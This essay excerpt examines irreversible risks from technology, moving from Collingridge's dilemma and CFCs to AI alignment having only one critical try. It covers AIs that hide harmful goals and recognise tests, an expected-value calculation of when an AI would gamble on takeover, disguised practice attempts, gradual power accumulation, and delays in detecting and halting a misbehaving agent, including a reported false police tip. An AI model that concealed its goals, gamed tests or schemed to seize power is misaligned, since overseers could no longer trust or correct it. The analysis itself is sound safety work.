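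The same article discusses three kinds of research that a few experts feared might threaten humanity: early gene-splicing experiments, high-energy particle colliders, and work that makes dangerous flu viruses easier to transmit. In the collider case, the worry was that a collision might set off a process that destroyed the Earth. Comparisons with better-known processes could place only weak limits on such risks. Scientists assessed the risks of the gene-splicing and collider experiments, went ahead, and nothing terrible happened. The article accepts that this could have been responsible risk management or luck, and the outcome cannot show which. Anyone deciding whether to run such an experiment has to rely on theory, because a disaster may leave no one to learn from it.

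### Collingridge's dilemma

By the time anyone sees a technology's harm, reversing it may be possible but too expensive. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the dilemma of control. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is obvious, firms and customers depend on the technology, so change is slow and costly.

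Refrigerator makers adopted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 because the gases were neither poisonous nor flammable. CFCs had been in use for more than forty years when two chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. The chemists based this forecast on chemistry, before anyone had found the hole over Antarctica. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit CFCs, but the gases last for decades, so the ozone layer will not fully recover until the middle of this century or later.

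*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the dilemma is often milder than Collingridge thought. Regulators can predict much of the harm from a new product, even one that may be hard to understand, because its smoke and waste follow familiar chemistry. The article finds control hardest when the cause of harm is new (as with CFCs), when the harm depends on how people respond, or when the technology is vaguely defined (as with artificial intelligence).

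Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies they could still change later, because he did not expect better prediction to solve the problem. With AI, this would include keeping the ability to manage without it, which becomes more expensive as firms let go of the people who used to do the work.

### Only one attempt to align a superhuman AI

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers must give an AI acceptable goals before it is powerful enough to kill them or resist correction, and that these goals must then hold in conditions nobody has been able to test. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, places the critical moment at the point, if there is one, when AIs gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. If they did try, nobody would be in a position to learn from the mistake.

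Earlier good behaviour might also be misleading, because an AI with harmful goals would have a reason to hide them until it could win. Suppose 20% of systems of some kind have such goals. If tests expose 90% of these systems and all the harmless ones pass, only 2.4% of the systems that pass are harmful. If the harmful systems recognise the tests and 95% of them pass, the figure is 19%, so passing is almost no evidence that a system is harmless.

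Carlsmith replies that people can still learn from failures that don't end in catastrophe, for instance by catching AIs that attempt to take over. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes similar replies by two other AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Sam Marks. Christiano expects experiments and trial and error to teach people a lot about alignment. Marks thinks AIs may start to deceive people before they are good at it. These replies are strong if flawed systems make their attempts early and clumsily, but much weaker if such systems can wait.

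Carlsmith also points out that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough. NASA sent Apollo crews around the Earth and then around the Moon, and Apollo 10 took a lander to within about 16 km of the surface before Apollo 11 touched down. Neil Armstrong still had to steer past a field of boulders in the last minutes, so the landing itself also relied on feedback. Such practice is less reliable when the system involved, unlike the Moon, may behave differently during tests.

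How much earlier experience helps depends on how large the last untested step is. It may help little if AI abilities jump from harmless to overwhelming within weeks. A reader commenting on *The problem*, an essay that presents AI as extremely dangerous, argues that three years of work with nearly human-level systems would make it far more complicated to judge whether a takeover was likely. Engineers would have time for many experiments, but would still have to judge whether the results applied to stronger systems.

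### An AI's bid for power is a gamble too

If people would discover a failed takeover and shut the AI down, the AI also gets only one attempt. Suppose success is worth 1 to it, exposure is worth 0, and continued cooperation is worth v. It should try only if the chance of success is greater than v. An AI that gets most of what it wants by cooperating (v = 0.9) would need to be more than 90% sure. An AI that expects a different system to replace it soon might have a v of only 0.05, and would gamble on a 10% chance. Most such gambles would fail, which would give people a warning.

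The AI would also have trouble estimating its chances. It would have no record of earlier takeovers to learn from, and the result would depend on how millions of people and many rival systems reacted. Barak and Edelman think no intelligence can make this kind of forecast reliably.

The AI would still have some advantages. It could choose the critical moment, and people might not know it had come. It could practise parts of the plan separately, such as breaking into a computer system or persuading an official, and a failure might look like an ordinary malfunction. Several AIs might also try. If 20 independent attempts each had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64%. This assumes that people do nothing after the first few failures, which seems unlikely unless the attempts happen almost simultaneously.

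AI could also gain power gradually, without a decisive gamble. Firms and governments could hand over more work each year because the AI did it well, until they could no longer run power grids, banks or armies without it. Each step would be worthwhile on its own, and the AI would not have to predict where the process led. Carlsmith's essay considers cases in which many AIs seek power without coordinating. People would have years to observe and correct a gradual process, so it weakens the argument that alignment must work the first time. But, as in Collingridge's dilemma, the process would become harder to reverse as people came to depend on the systems.

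### Turning one attempt into many

Tests, pilot projects and staged releases replace one large decision with a series of smaller ones. Their value depends partly on how many trials they include. If a system passes 300 independent tests without a failure, the tester can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. In a system that people use a million times a day, a failure rate just below 1% could still mean almost 10,000 failures a day. A fault that appears once in 10,000 uses has only about a 10% chance of showing up in 1,000 tests. A pilot with 30,000 uses has about a 95% chance of revealing it, and would produce about three failures on average.

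Each stage must also last longer than the harm takes to appear. Suppose a company doubles its users every week and the harm takes eight weeks to appear. By the time the first users show signs of harm, the company will have 256 times as many users as it started with. The company doesn't have to know what the harm will be, but it has to estimate how long the harm might stay hidden.

Some dangers appear only at full scale. A pilot with a thousand users cannot show how a system would affect elections or the job market if a billion people used it. A test in a sealed laboratory also cannot fully show how an AI would act with real power, especially if the AI can tell that it is being tested. A small trial is evidence about these dangers only to the extent that someone has a good theory of how its results relate to real use.

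Halting work has value only if it brings information that could change the decision, as in Arrow and Fisher's analysis of wild land. Scientists can often gather that information only by running smaller experiments during the pause. In the 1970s, biologists paused their gene-splicing experiments while experts assessed the risks, then resumed them under stricter laboratory rules.

### Time to notice and time to stop

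OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but someone has to give the order first. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. *Fortune* reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

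The two figures come from different companies and measure different parts of the loop, but any overseer must both detect a problem and halt the agent, so the total delay matters, as in stick balancing. An agent that takes one action a second could take 35 actions during the 35 seconds a halt needs to take effect, and about five million during the two months before anyone notices that something is wrong. Making the halt faster would therefore barely reduce the total delay until detection improved.

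Software that reads a model's actions as they happen could raise an alarm within seconds rather than months, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour its designers thought of. But stopping the model does not recall a message it has already sent or a file it has copied. The false tip did little damage because the site marked it as spam. If an action could do serious harm that nobody can undo, such as publishing the design of a weapon, a person or program has to check it beforehand, which requires predicting its consequences.
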